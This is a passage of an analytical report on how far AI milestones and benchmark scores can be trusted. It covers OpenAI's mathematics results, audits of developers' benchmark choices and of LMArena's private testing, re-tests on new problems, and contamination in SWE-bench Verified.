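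In this case, the number of problems attempted is known. OpenAI tried six Millennium problems and solved one, but it did not try them equally hard. Nearly 100 copies of the model, working together as "agents", solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. The five failures are therefore weak evidence about what the model could have done on those problems with the resources given to Navier–Stokes.

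The successful group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. Across all the problems, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens of output, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would then cost about $6.5 million, more than 30,000 times the average token cost of a solution in August.

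People also steered the work. Staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, chose easier problems for them to work on first, and told them about the frictionless result. Staff also used another OpenAI program, Codex, to gather the best insights from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that found the proof. The agents produced the mathematical arguments, and a good research director guides a human team in much the same way, but this process is very different from giving a model a famous problem and leaving it to work alone.

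The rumour turned out to be about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. On 7 September, they announced a breakdown of the frictionless equations under an external force, which they had found using several AI models. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. According to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck replied, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." OpenAI said nobody had looked at the pair's data, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck also denied trying to strip one of the two of credit and apologised for one remark.

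There is no proof that OpenAI copied anything. Both teams' approach to Navier–Stokes builds on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and the official problem statement mentions external forces, so the agents could have arrived at it independently. Even a vague rumour can help, though, because people try harder at a problem once they think it can be solved. The race also made the mathematics harder to read. Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted weeks to make their AI-written proofs presentable, and Buckmaster apologised for the state in which they published them.

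OpenAI's proof answers the Clay Institute's question, but perhaps not the one most experts had in mind, which was whether a fluid can break down on its own. The official statement also accepts a breakdown caused by an outside force, and OpenAI's agents used a very contrived one. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians proved within two weeks that this breakdown disappears without the force. "The most important problem is unsolved," said Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago. Córdoba defended the version with a force because every real fluid is subject to one.

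This is a problem of construct validity. The official wording was a proxy for a deeper question, and the agents succeeded where the wording was most permissive. OpenAI stated which version it had solved, and it had assigned agents to all four. Silvestre's objection does not apply to OpenAI's result on frictionless fluids, which involves no outside force. That result got much less attention because it carried no prize.

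### The October release and its denominator

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. This time it also disclosed how many problems it had posed to the model, about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The papers therefore covered about 9.3% of the problems posed.

Not all 372 are full solutions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% and to have solved special cases of another 27%. They also found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The success rate therefore depends on what counts as a success:

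| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution, as claimed by OpenAI | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The bottom row is too strict an estimate of how many results are correct, because most sound mathematics has never been checked in Lean. The top row is probably slightly too high. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in work at this level. Some results also depend on others. For example, the answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other results from the same release.

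A Lean check confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Nobody had yet done so for the whole release when Leech and colleagues wrote. This comparison is easy for some results, including one of the most celebrated, which restricts where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. These zeros govern the spacing of prime numbers. The result's formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for error.

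Even the lowest figure in the table is remarkable, because human mathematicians had failed to solve these problems. It is less clear how well the model would do on other problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI had shared neither its failure rates nor how it selected the problems. His complaint about failures was too harsh, since the total of 4,000 gives at least an overall rate, but he was right about selection. If staff favoured problems that looked within reach, the model would do worse on a random one. The publicly available GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the 68 Erdős problems that Bloom picked for interest and difficulty.

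The model's successes included 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, according to a ranking that Leech and colleagues cite. If OpenAI posed all 500, the model succeeded on 18% of them and about 8% of the other problems. The comparison is rough because AI models made the ranking, but if the model had solved only neglected problems, one would expect a lower success rate on the important ones.

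OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average computing used per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000. As in August, the figure covers only successes. If each failure used as much computing, each result cost nearly 11 times that (4,000/372), or roughly $1,100 to $11,000, which would still be very cheap for research. OpenAI noted that the most famous result, on the zeta function, did not come from its standard procedure, so it may have cost far more.

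People seem to have helped the model much less than in September. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 results, so outsiders have to rely on its account of the other 362.

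Mathematicians who knew the problems were mostly amazed. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems of his field, group theory, on the list. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems and called the solutions "deeply creative". These are gut reactions that people chose to send to a blog within days, before anyone had checked most of the papers, and they may not be typical. The reactions suggest that the model's ability extends across much of mathematics, but they are not evidence about work in which nobody can state the goal precisely or check the answer.

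### Solving problems and understanding them

Some mathematicians had objected to the pursuit of milestones well before October. About 60 researchers and policymakers met at Leiden University in the autumn of 2025 to discuss AI in mathematics. Some of them spent months writing the Leiden Declaration, which came out in June 2026. They feared that companies would choose problems that showcase their models but matter little to mathematics. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, the declaration's main demands are that researchers disclose their use of AI and credit earlier work, that journals have every paper reviewed, and that public money help universities keep up with companies.

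On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, signed by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, including himself. They argue that mathematicians want to understand, and that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for this. The proxy used to be reliable because a person who solved a famous problem had almost certainly had a new idea, which colleagues then discussed and simplified until a student could learn it from a textbook. Companies that use problems as benchmarks can skip this process. They rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or properly citing earlier ones. The signatories fear that mass production of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas, and that mathematicians will no longer pass ideas on to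 each other and to students.

Goodhart's law applies to famous open problems in mathematics, and it also affects what a milestone shows about AI. If a model can settle a famous problem without a new idea, its success is weaker evidence of inventiveness than the same success would be for a person.

The evidence for the harm is mixed so far. The missing citations in August and the hurried papers in September support the complaint about haste. But the unit distance result led to new work by humans within weeks, and another paper built on the zeta result within four days of its release. The signatories' most serious worry, about students and the long-term health of the field, will take years to test.

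More careful publication would do least to fix the loss of open problems. If companies took six months over every paper, the ideas would be clearer and the credit fairer, but the problems would still be gone. Wilton regards open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades, which gives them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Students can still learn by looking for a simpler proof of a known result, though this earns much less recognition than proving it first. Sauer drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same release, that mathematicians should "radically expand" their view of what they do.

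OpenAI changed some of its practices after the declaration. For the October release, it drew on recommendations from an independent advisory group of mathematicians, and it promised to improve citations and exposition and to fund workshops on understanding AI's results. It maintained that testing its models on mathematics was important for building tools that help scientists. These changes did not slow the release of results, since the 722 papers appeared less than four weeks after the medallists complained about the pace.

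## Audits of release announcements and of a public leaderboard

Unlike case histories, audits can show how common a practice is, because auditors check a whole set of announcements or models in the same way. Two audits bear directly on AI milestones. One covers the benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned in their 2025 model releases, and the other covers about two million battles on LMArena, the leaderboard where Meta's Llama 4 Maverick briefly held second place.

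### Which benchmarks developers choose to mention

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, read the announcements of 139 generative AI models. They chose developers based on how their models performed on LMArena and on their presence in Stanford University's list of notable models. Seven of the developers are American or European, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and four are Chinese. They recorded every benchmark named in the main press release or blog post. They skipped research papers and model cards (the technical documents that accompany many releases) because they wanted to know what developers tell the general public.

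Developers mentioned no benchmark in 27 announcements. In the other 112, they named 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in a single release. The most popular was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics contest, which appeared in 46.8% of announcements. The 15th most popular appeared in only 16%. Someone comparing two new models may therefore find few tests that both developers reported.

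The 38.5% figure overstates how much the announcements differed, because it gives a test that one developer used once the same weight as AIME 2025. According to the paper's breakdown, 49 benchmarks appeared in six or more releases, so the 89 one-off benchmarks can account for at most about 13% of all mentions. Most of the scores came from tests that at least one other release also used, though sometimes that release came from the same developer.

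Benchmark authors increasingly work in industry. Of the roughly 2,400 people who wrote the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% had industry affiliations and 39.0% academic ones. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. These are shares of people, so each benchmark is weighted by its number of authors. The number of in-house benchmarks shows developers' influence more directly. Developers reported their own models' scores on 36 benchmarks that they had fully or partly written, and OpenAI alone used ten of its own. More than half of the 36 dated from 2025, compared with 28.1% of all the benchmarks.

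A developer may write a test because no good one exists, and rivals sometimes adopt it. SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, was the eighth most popular benchmark across all 11 developers. Baack and colleagues did not check whether in-house tests favour their owners' models.

Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Some of this is harmless, since programming requires reasoning, and Alibaba's label "text" may just be a way to organise a table. But readers who see a high score under "reasoning" will probably infer a broader ability than they would from the same score under "coding".

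The popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning can mislead readers in a similar way. About three quarters of announcements cited at least one of the five most popular: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MMMU, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. GPQA Diamond covers only chemistry, physics and a little biology. Its creators designed it for research on how people can supervise AI systems whose answers are hard to check, but developers mostly cite it as a measure of ability. Humanity's Last Exam covers many more fields, but 41% of its questions are on mathematics. High scores on these two tests are better evidence of ability in science than in law or history.

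Criticism of a test does not seem to make developers drop it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts the answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the test's mentions in the audit came after that estimate. Developers may have kept reporting scores on the test partly because readers expected them and would have found their absence suspicious.

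### Other explanations for the fragmentation

Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks less as standardised measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. The shifting labels and the in-house tests fit this conclusion. The fragmentation is weaker evidence, because honest developers would also produce much of it.

Specialisation is one innocent reason a benchmark can appear in only one release. The researchers' definition of a generative model includes models that produce images, audio or video, and developers would not test a speech model on programming problems. Among the benchmarks that developers cited for closed models, 23.7% appeared in a single release, compared with 39.3% for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Closed releases are more often general-purpose flagships, so specialised open models may well explain part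 of the difference.

Developers also have good reason to replace saturated tests. Almost 72% of the benchmarks were from the previous three years. All 12 benchmarks of strategic planning dated from 2025, as did seven of the 13 that test how well models use software tools. Over the year, developers cited mathematics and coding tests less often and tests of agents more often, as one would expect when they began to sell agents. New tests also need time to spread, so a benchmark released in November 2025 could hardly have appeared in many announcements that year, even if every developer liked it.

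Scores on the tests that developers left out would help to separate these explanations from selective reporting. But nobody outside the companies has a full list of the tests they ran, and the audit recorded which benchmarks developers mentioned, not how their models compared on the others. The audit is good evidence that announcements are hard to compare, but it cannot show how often developers chose a test because the result was flattering.

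The study has other limits. It covers only one year, so its claim that independent benchmarks are in decline rests on the benchmarks' dates, not on announcements from earlier years. One researcher categorized the benchmarks, though the other two reviewed the categories. None of the 231 benchmarks tested for safety issues such as bias or vulnerability to malicious prompts, but developers usually report those results in model cards, which the audit excluded.

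### How LMArena turns votes into ratings

LMArena compares models on requests that visitors type themselves, not on a fixed set of questions. In each comparison, which LMArena calls a battle, a visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one or declares a tie. Ranking models by the share of battles they win would overrate those that mostly met weak opponents.

LMArena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that can also rank chess players or sports teams. It gives each AI model *i* a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

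probability that *i* beats *j* = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. If model A wins two thirds of its battles against B, and B wins two thirds of its battles against C, their strengths are in the ratio 4:2:1. A should therefore win 4/5 of its battles against C, even if the two have never been compared directly. LMArena reports strength on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling adds about 120 points, so it would rate A about 240 points above C.

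The Bradley–Terry calculation works only if a chain of battles connects all the models, users' requests do not change too much over time, and the votes come from an unbiased sample of battles. Selective disclosure breaks the last assumption, because the calculation treats the best of 27 variants as if it had been the only one.

### What the LMArena audit found

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and 12 colleagues, covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS later accepted the paper. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits its own models to LMArena. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few battles. They disclosed this, but Cohere would probably benefit from the changes they recommend.

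To find private variants, the researchers collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They found 27 variants from Meta, or 43 including those on LMArena's separate leaderboard for image understanding. Google had ten, the startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Some attributions may be wrong, since a model's answer about its maker can be incorrect. Meta also released Llama 4 just after this period, so other companies may have tested just as heavily at other times.

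The audit shows that private testing went well beyond the Maverick episode and was much more common among large developers than small ones. But it doesn't show why developers tested privately. A developer might test ten variants to find the one users like best, which is a sensible way to build a product, or to get a lucky score, and the evidence would look the same in either case. The researchers also could not see the ratings of withdrawn variants, so they could not measure how much any company had gained.

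"The Leaderboard Illusion" tried to estimate the gain from submitting several models and keeping the best score, using the Aya-Vision submissions described in the theoretical section. Two identical copies of one model scored 17 points apart, and two variants of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine other models between them. If the published margins of error are 95% intervals, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the first about a quarter of the time, and one as large as the second only about 3% of the time. The first gap is therefore unremarkable, while the second suggests that a developer can gain more by choosing among different variants than by resubmitting the same one. In a simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could choose among several variants.

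LMArena also showed some developers' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in about 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.4% for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. These peaks exaggerate the usual difference. Over the whole period, Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data, Google's received 19.2%, and 83 open-weight models combined received 29.7%.

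Retiring models can also distort ratings, because users' requests change. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that LMArena retired early has a rating based on the old mix of requests. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one before the mix changed reordered the other three. The simulation doesn't measure how much retirement distorted the real ranking.

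The researchers counted 205 models that LMArena had almost stopped showing, although its code listed only 47 as retired. The two groups must overlap, because the audit covered only 243 models, so the number retired without notice may be closer to 160. The bias against open models was modest. LMArena had retired about 88% of them, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

### Training on Arena data

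More battles also give a developer more examples of what LMArena's users ask, because a company that runs its own model can keep every prompt users send it. To test whether this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from LMArena. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from LMArena's users, and used GPT-4o to judge its answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

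| Training data from LMArena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell slightly. If human voters had agreed with GPT-4o's judgments, the rise would have been worth about 200 rating points, far more than luck could add. The researchers suspect that companies with more data and more time to tune their models could gain even more.

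They conclude that training on Arena data produces overfitting. That may be right, but the flat MMLU scores are weak evidence for it. MMLU mainly tests knowledge, and practice at conversation is unlikely to add much of that. A better test would use conversations from people who do not visit LMArena. If the trained model also did better on those conversations, it would have learned something useful about answering requests.

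### Arena's reply

LMArena disputed most of the findings but agreed to some changes. It was right about several details. Its main objection, covered in the theoretical section, was that the simulation overstated the gain from luck, which LMArena put at about 11 points. *Feedback on Figure 7* adds that finding the best variant is "part of a benchmark's job". This justifies selecting a truly better model, but not keeping the other scores secret.

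LMArena also objected that the two identical copies of Aya-Vision had overlapping margins of error, and that an early version of the paper left those margins out. The margins do overlap, and the May 2025 version includes them.

LMArena responded to the training experiment by noting that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, so a 112% gain on it is weak evidence of how people would vote. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlate 98.6% with LMArena's rankings. But that correlation holds across models trained in many different ways. It could be much weaker for a model trained specifically on such prompts, as *causal* Goodhart would predict.

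The dispute about open models was partly over definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for these models' share and gave its own as 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, whose developers publish materials such as training data as well as the model weights. In the May version of the paper, the shares for open-source models (8.9%) and open-weight models (29.7%) add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

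LMArena denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as its system had room for and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. In early 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also pointed out that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer could test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy was unclear on this. Small laboratories may not have known that they could do what Meta did. LMArena said the numbers of battles were unequal because it shows the best models more often, as users prefer them.

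Willison thought LMArena's reply missed the central problem. LMArena had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. He objected that a company could still test dozens of models and keep all but the best score secret, which rewards gaming and hides useful information about how good its other models are. His objection remains strong even if the gain from luck is only 11 points.

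### What Arena has changed

LMArena's policy of May 2025 allowed every developer to test several variants (LMArena, 2025). If a developer had tested more than ten at once, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had collected 2,000 fresh votes. In September it extended the label, now called "preliminary", to any model a developer had first tested anonymously, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

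New votes dilute the effect of a lucky start but may not remove it. If 3,000 early votes inflated a model's score by 11 points, and Arena pooled them with 2,000 unbiased votes, about 6.6 points of inflation would remain. Reducing the inflation to about one point would take about 30,000 votes in total.

Arena has also changed how it calculates ratings. Since July 2025 it has given less weight to common types of battles, which reduces the effect of unequal sampling on ratings. The change widened the margins of error and produced more ties. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from people with abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 it corrected for two new biases in votes from its ordinary chat service, including a preference for the answer on the left.

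A newer rule addresses the Maverick problem. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required developers seeking a rating before release to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one they would release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy as it stood in late October 2026, can be compared with the five changes that Singh and colleagues had recommended:

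| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every tested variant permanently | Arena gives the results of anonymous tests to the developer privately |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit beyond what Arena's system can handle |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No quotas |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
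| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has therefore become more open about retired models and fairer in how it counts votes, but it has not adopted the recommendations on private testing. In its May 2025 policy, Arena committed to publishing all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year, but in the 2026 versions it promises only "a fraction" of the data. Arena still gives developers conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models, so the advantage that the training experiment tried to measure remains.

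### Later checks on leaderboards

Later research found that many rankings are too close to call even without private testing. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) identified the votes that most affected LMArena's ranking and found that removing a handful of them could change the top places. Leaderboards for images, web design and search were similarly fragile. This is a worst case, because random errors would rarely affect exactly those votes, but it shows that the leading models were nearly tied. The paper also cites an earlier study in which manipulating a few hundred of 1.7 million votes significantly changed the top rankings.

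The Bradley–Terry model fits most battles well. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) compares the results of direct battles with predictions based on each model's results against shared opponents. The two agree almost perfectly for unrelated models, but when two versions of the same model compete, the better one wins more often than predicted. For example, a new version predicted to beat its predecessor 60% of the time will win about 63% of their battles. An error of this size matters little to most users, but Arena often compares a new model with its predecessor just after launch, when the developer is most likely to announce a record.

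Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages scores on six fixed benchmarks. They tested 394 cases in which one developer's model ranked directly above another's. Only three of the leads were statistically significant, even assuming that nobody had tested private variants. The median lead was about one sixth of its standard error. Most one-place differences on this leaderboard therefore do not show which model is better, and private testing matters mainly for the few leads that look convincing.

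For those few, Yang and Chen calculated how many private variants a developer could have tested before the lead stopped being significant. That number depends on how similar the variants are, because near-copies tend to fail on the same questions and so give a developer fewer chances of a lucky score. In their examples, testing 27 related variants raised the lead needed for significance only as much as testing 5 to 19 independent ones would. The best-of-N calculation in the theoretical section assumed independent errors, so it may overstate the gain from luck when variants are closely related. The top model's lead was significant before accounting for private variants. Had its developer chosen it from 27 variants, the lead would have stayed significant only if they were very similar.

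There is no evidence that its developer did this. Meta's 27 variants were on LMArena, and Yang and Chen used the number only as an example. They could not estimate how much private testing took place, because a leaderboard doesn't show the losing variants or how many there were.

All eight computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. Four wanted to know more about who the voters were. Eight people are too few to represent the profession, but their approach seems reasonable, because a 200-point difference on LMArena still shows a strong preference among its users, even if a ten-point difference may show nothing.

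## Re-tests on new or hidden problems

Audits show how developers can make their scores look better, but not how much better. To measure that, researchers can give the same AI systems new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Suppose a model scores 90% on a famous test and 80% on a newly written copy of it. Contamination or overfitting may have raised the old score, but the new questions may also be harder, or the model may have been lucky the first time. Researchers can easily calculate the likely effect of luck from the number of questions. Difficulty is much harder to rule out, so it helps to compare how far different models' scores fall. Harder questions should lower every model's score, while overfitting should lower scores most for the models whose developers relied most on the old test.

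### Rebuilt tests of image recognition and arithmetic

Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedure, collecting photographs from Flickr and paying workers to confirm what each one showed. By then, researchers had been reporting scores on the original images for most of a decade. Every model scored lower on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, a drop the team equated to about five years of progress.

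The pattern of these losses doesn't fit severe overfitting, even though their size suggests it. The models stayed in almost the same order, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one, so the best models lost slightly less than the weaker ones. If years of tuning to the old images had produced the records, the record-holders should have lost the most.

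Logan Engstrom and colleagues found a better explanation in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). Recht's team had matched new photographs to old ones by the share of workers who agreed with the label. Only a few workers had looked at each photograph, so some confusing pictures got a high share by luck and entered the new test. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, affecting the re-test itself. After the correction for this effect, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5 points either way.

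Researchers ran a similar re-test on language models in 2024. Nearly every developer once reported scores on GSM8K, a set of word problems in school arithmetic. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new problems of matching difficulty, called GSM1k, without help from AI. The final version of the paper reports that some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems (13 in the first version). The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every model size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lost little or nothing.

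Memorisation seems to explain part of this. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact wording of GSM8K's questions, a sign that they had seen them in training, tended to show larger drops on GSM1k. But this accounted for only about a third of the variation between models. The ranking again changed little, and models with large drops could still solve many of the new problems.

The good result for the leading developers is weaker evidence against overfitting than it appears, because their models were already close to the maximum score on GSM8K. A model that can solve 95% of new problems can gain at most five percentage points from memorised answers. Overfitting would have been easier to detect on a harder test.

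A re-test also can't detect practice at a whole type of question. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older and newer open models the same extra training on material like that in two popular benchmarks. Newer models then no longer did better than older ones trained with similar amounts of computing, so much of their apparent advantage had come from preparation for that kind of test. The same preparation would also have raised scores on new questions in the same format, so GSM1k would have missed it.

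### Benchmarks that developers report and benchmarks they ignore

A different design avoids the need to write new questions. If developers tune their models to famous tests, or report only flattering results, their models should look more capable on the tests they publicise than on tests they don't mention. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, checked this with a statistical model that puts AI models and benchmarks on one scale:

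score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2 and the model is half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty, it scores 73%. A computer finds the values that best fit the known scores, here 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These values can then be used to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

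To test for gaming, Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the benchmarks that developers did not report tended to be newer and harder. This left nine reported benchmarks and ten unreported ones. Putting the two groups on the same scale requires a shared benchmark, so the researchers placed each benchmark in both groups in turn and averaged the results.

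Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues then split the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each shared benchmark. These random splits produced such a gap between 10% and 37% of the time, too often for it to be statistically significant.

The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, or 0.69 after April 2024, so a gap of 0.12 equals two to three months of progress. With α at 2, that gap would raise a score of 73% to about 78%. A bias of that size would hardly affect a graph of long-term progress, but it is close to the whole difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on the same scale (0.14 units). If some developers benefited from it more than others, it could easily determine which company holds a record.

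This is the best general evidence that gaming is limited, and it should make people more sceptical of claims that benchmark progress is mostly an illusion. But the test could miss a good deal:

- It has little statistical power. As a rough estimate from the reported probabilities, the gap would have had to reach 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to five months of progress, to count as significant.
- Tuning can spill over. A developer that trains heavily for a famous coding benchmark will probably also do better on an obscure one. If the model has become a better programmer, no distortion has occurred. If it has only learned habits that suit automatic marking, both scores are too high and the gap between them stays small.
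- Reporting a benchmark is an imperfect sign of tuning to it. A company can report a test it never prepared for, or prepare for one it never reports.
- The researchers avoided models that somebody had heavily optimised for a single benchmark, because such models would distort the scale. This was sensible for their main purpose but probably removed some of the worst cases.
- The figure is an average over all models, so one developer's gaming could disappear in it.

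The same data contain hints of specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which developers report widely, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, an image benchmark that none of the eight developers had reported. Gemini's strength there is very unlikely to reflect an attempt to win publicity, which is a reason not to treat all uneven scores as gaming. Google DeepMind paid for the study and employs two of its five authors, so it had an interest in the result. But the method and code are public, and the paper presents its finding as a lack of evidence for gaming rather than proof that none occurred.

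### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

The SWE-bench Verified benchmark consists of 500 real bugs and requests from 12 open-source software projects. A model reads the description of each one and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty tasks from an older set. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

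The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the slow progress. It chose the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests check fixes for three problems, but the description covers only one.

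OpenAI picked those 138 tasks because models failed them, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If none of those 82 could be passed honestly and every other task were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, three points above the record.

Memorised answers, by contrast, raised scores. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required the parameter `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 using memorised knowledge like this, contamination added about six points to its score.

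OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models over up to 15 turns for each task, to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or details of it, for some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much. OpenAI did not report what share of the tasks the models remembered, so the overall effect is hard to estimate. The tasks come from popular public software that any AI developer would want in its training data, so the models' recall is not a sign of cheating.

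OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real programming. That is plausible for the last few points, where most of the remaining tasks were faulty or could be answered from memory, but it does not invalidate the much larger gains of earlier years. Faulty tests lowered models' scores and memorised answers raised them, so the audit does not show whether the record of 80.9% was too high or too low.

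OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model that could reproduce a complete fix. Comparing a model's scores on the older and newer benchmarks would not measure the distortion, because the newer tasks are harder.

### First Proof: unpublished problems and expert graders

Mathematicians have found a way to test AI on research problems that no model can have memorised. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a paper with ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never posted the answers or presented them in a talk. They put encrypted answers online and released the key a week later, so that anyone could try the questions first.

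The questions were closer to ordinary research than olympiad problems are, since most were intermediate steps in larger projects. They still covered only the last stage of research, after somebody has found the right question. Abouzaid and colleagues warned that ten questions without a formal marking scheme were not a benchmark. In their own trials, the best public systems failed many of the questions when given one attempt.

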